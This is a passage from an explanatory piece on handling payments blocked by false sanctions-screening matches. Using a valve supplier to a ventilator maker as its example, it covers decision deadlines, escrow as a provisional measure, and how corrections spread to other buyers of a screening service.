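| 8 | A compliance officer checks them against the company register and the sanctions entry. |
| 24 (Tuesday) | If doubt remains, a senior officer takes over and calls OFAC's hotline. |
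| 48 (Wednesday) | The payment leaves. |
| 72 (Thursday) | The money arrives and the supplier ships the valves. |
| 96 (Friday) | The valves arrive as the old stock runs out. |

The checks may take less than an hour, and most of the schedule is spare time in case someone is busy or a document is missing. Without notice, there is no spare time. If the supplier first learns of the problem when it asks about its invoice on Wednesday afternoon, even an instant decision comes too late. A five-day queue would also be too slow, because the officer would not reach the case until the following Monday.

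None of the legal deadlines compared earlier is short enough either. The law mostly allows for exclusions that last months, so a company that wants to save a delivery has to set its own deadline based on when the harm begins.

The company also has to decide what happens if the deadline passes without a decision. Automatic release would be convenient when the block enforces a spending limit, but it could break the law if the supplier were under sanctions. A possible sanctions match should go to a named person who has the authority to decide and has to explain any further delay.

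A provisional measure can gain more time. Suppose the guard stops the payment because the supplier's bank details have changed, which can be a sign of invoice fraud. Only the bank account is in doubt, so the supplier can ship the valves while the buyer holds the money and confirms the new account by calling a number already on file. Shipping before payment is a risk for the supplier, which the buyer could reduce by putting the money in escrow, where a third party holds it and pays the supplier once the details are confirmed.

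While a sanctions match is unresolved, the ventilator maker must establish who the supplier is before it accepts the valves, because US sanctions generally forbid a company to receive goods from a blocked party as well as to pay it, unless OFAC has licensed the deal. The supplier can still pack the valves and book a lorry, since it knows that it is not the shipping company it was matched with. Once the compliance officer clears the match, the buyer can promise in writing that the payment is on its way. If the supplier ships immediately on that promise instead of waiting for the transfer, the deadline for the officer's decision moves from Wednesday to Thursday morning.

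### Correcting the shared record

Clearing one payment does not prevent the same false match on next month's invoice, or at nine other buyers that use the same screening service. If the mistake is in the sanctions list, OFAC has to correct it. In July 2026, for example, the US Treasury removed accidental duplicate entries for people or property. If the list is right but the match is wrong, as in the valve supplier's case, the screening service has to correct its records and send the correction to every customer.

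Individuals have some legal help in getting corrections passed on. In the United States, someone who gets an error deleted from a credit report can require the agency to notify lenders that received the report in the previous six months. Under the GDPR, an organisation that corrects personal data must normally inform everyone it disclosed the data to. The valve supplier has no such right because it is a company. It can ask the screening service for a correction, but only after someone tells it which service the buyer uses. Buyers could solve this by requiring the service, in its contract, to accept corrections from the companies it screens.

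The correction should identify the supplier by its registration number, name the sanctions entry it does not match, and include the evidence and the date. Approving the supplier's name alone could let through a sanctioned company with the same name. The approval should also lapse when the sanctions entry or the supplier's ownership changes, since a sanctioned company could later buy the supplier.

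Sharing corrections could lead all ten buyers to start paying a prohibited company that deceived only one reviewer. A second reviewer should therefore check the evidence before the service distributes the correction, and each buyer should be able to see that evidence and disagree.

The service also needs to confirm that the correction worked, because a buyer's old copy of the record could keep blocking the supplier, much as Discord's bug kept cleared users banned. Each buyer can check by running a test payment to the supplier through its guard, without sending money, before the next invoice is due.
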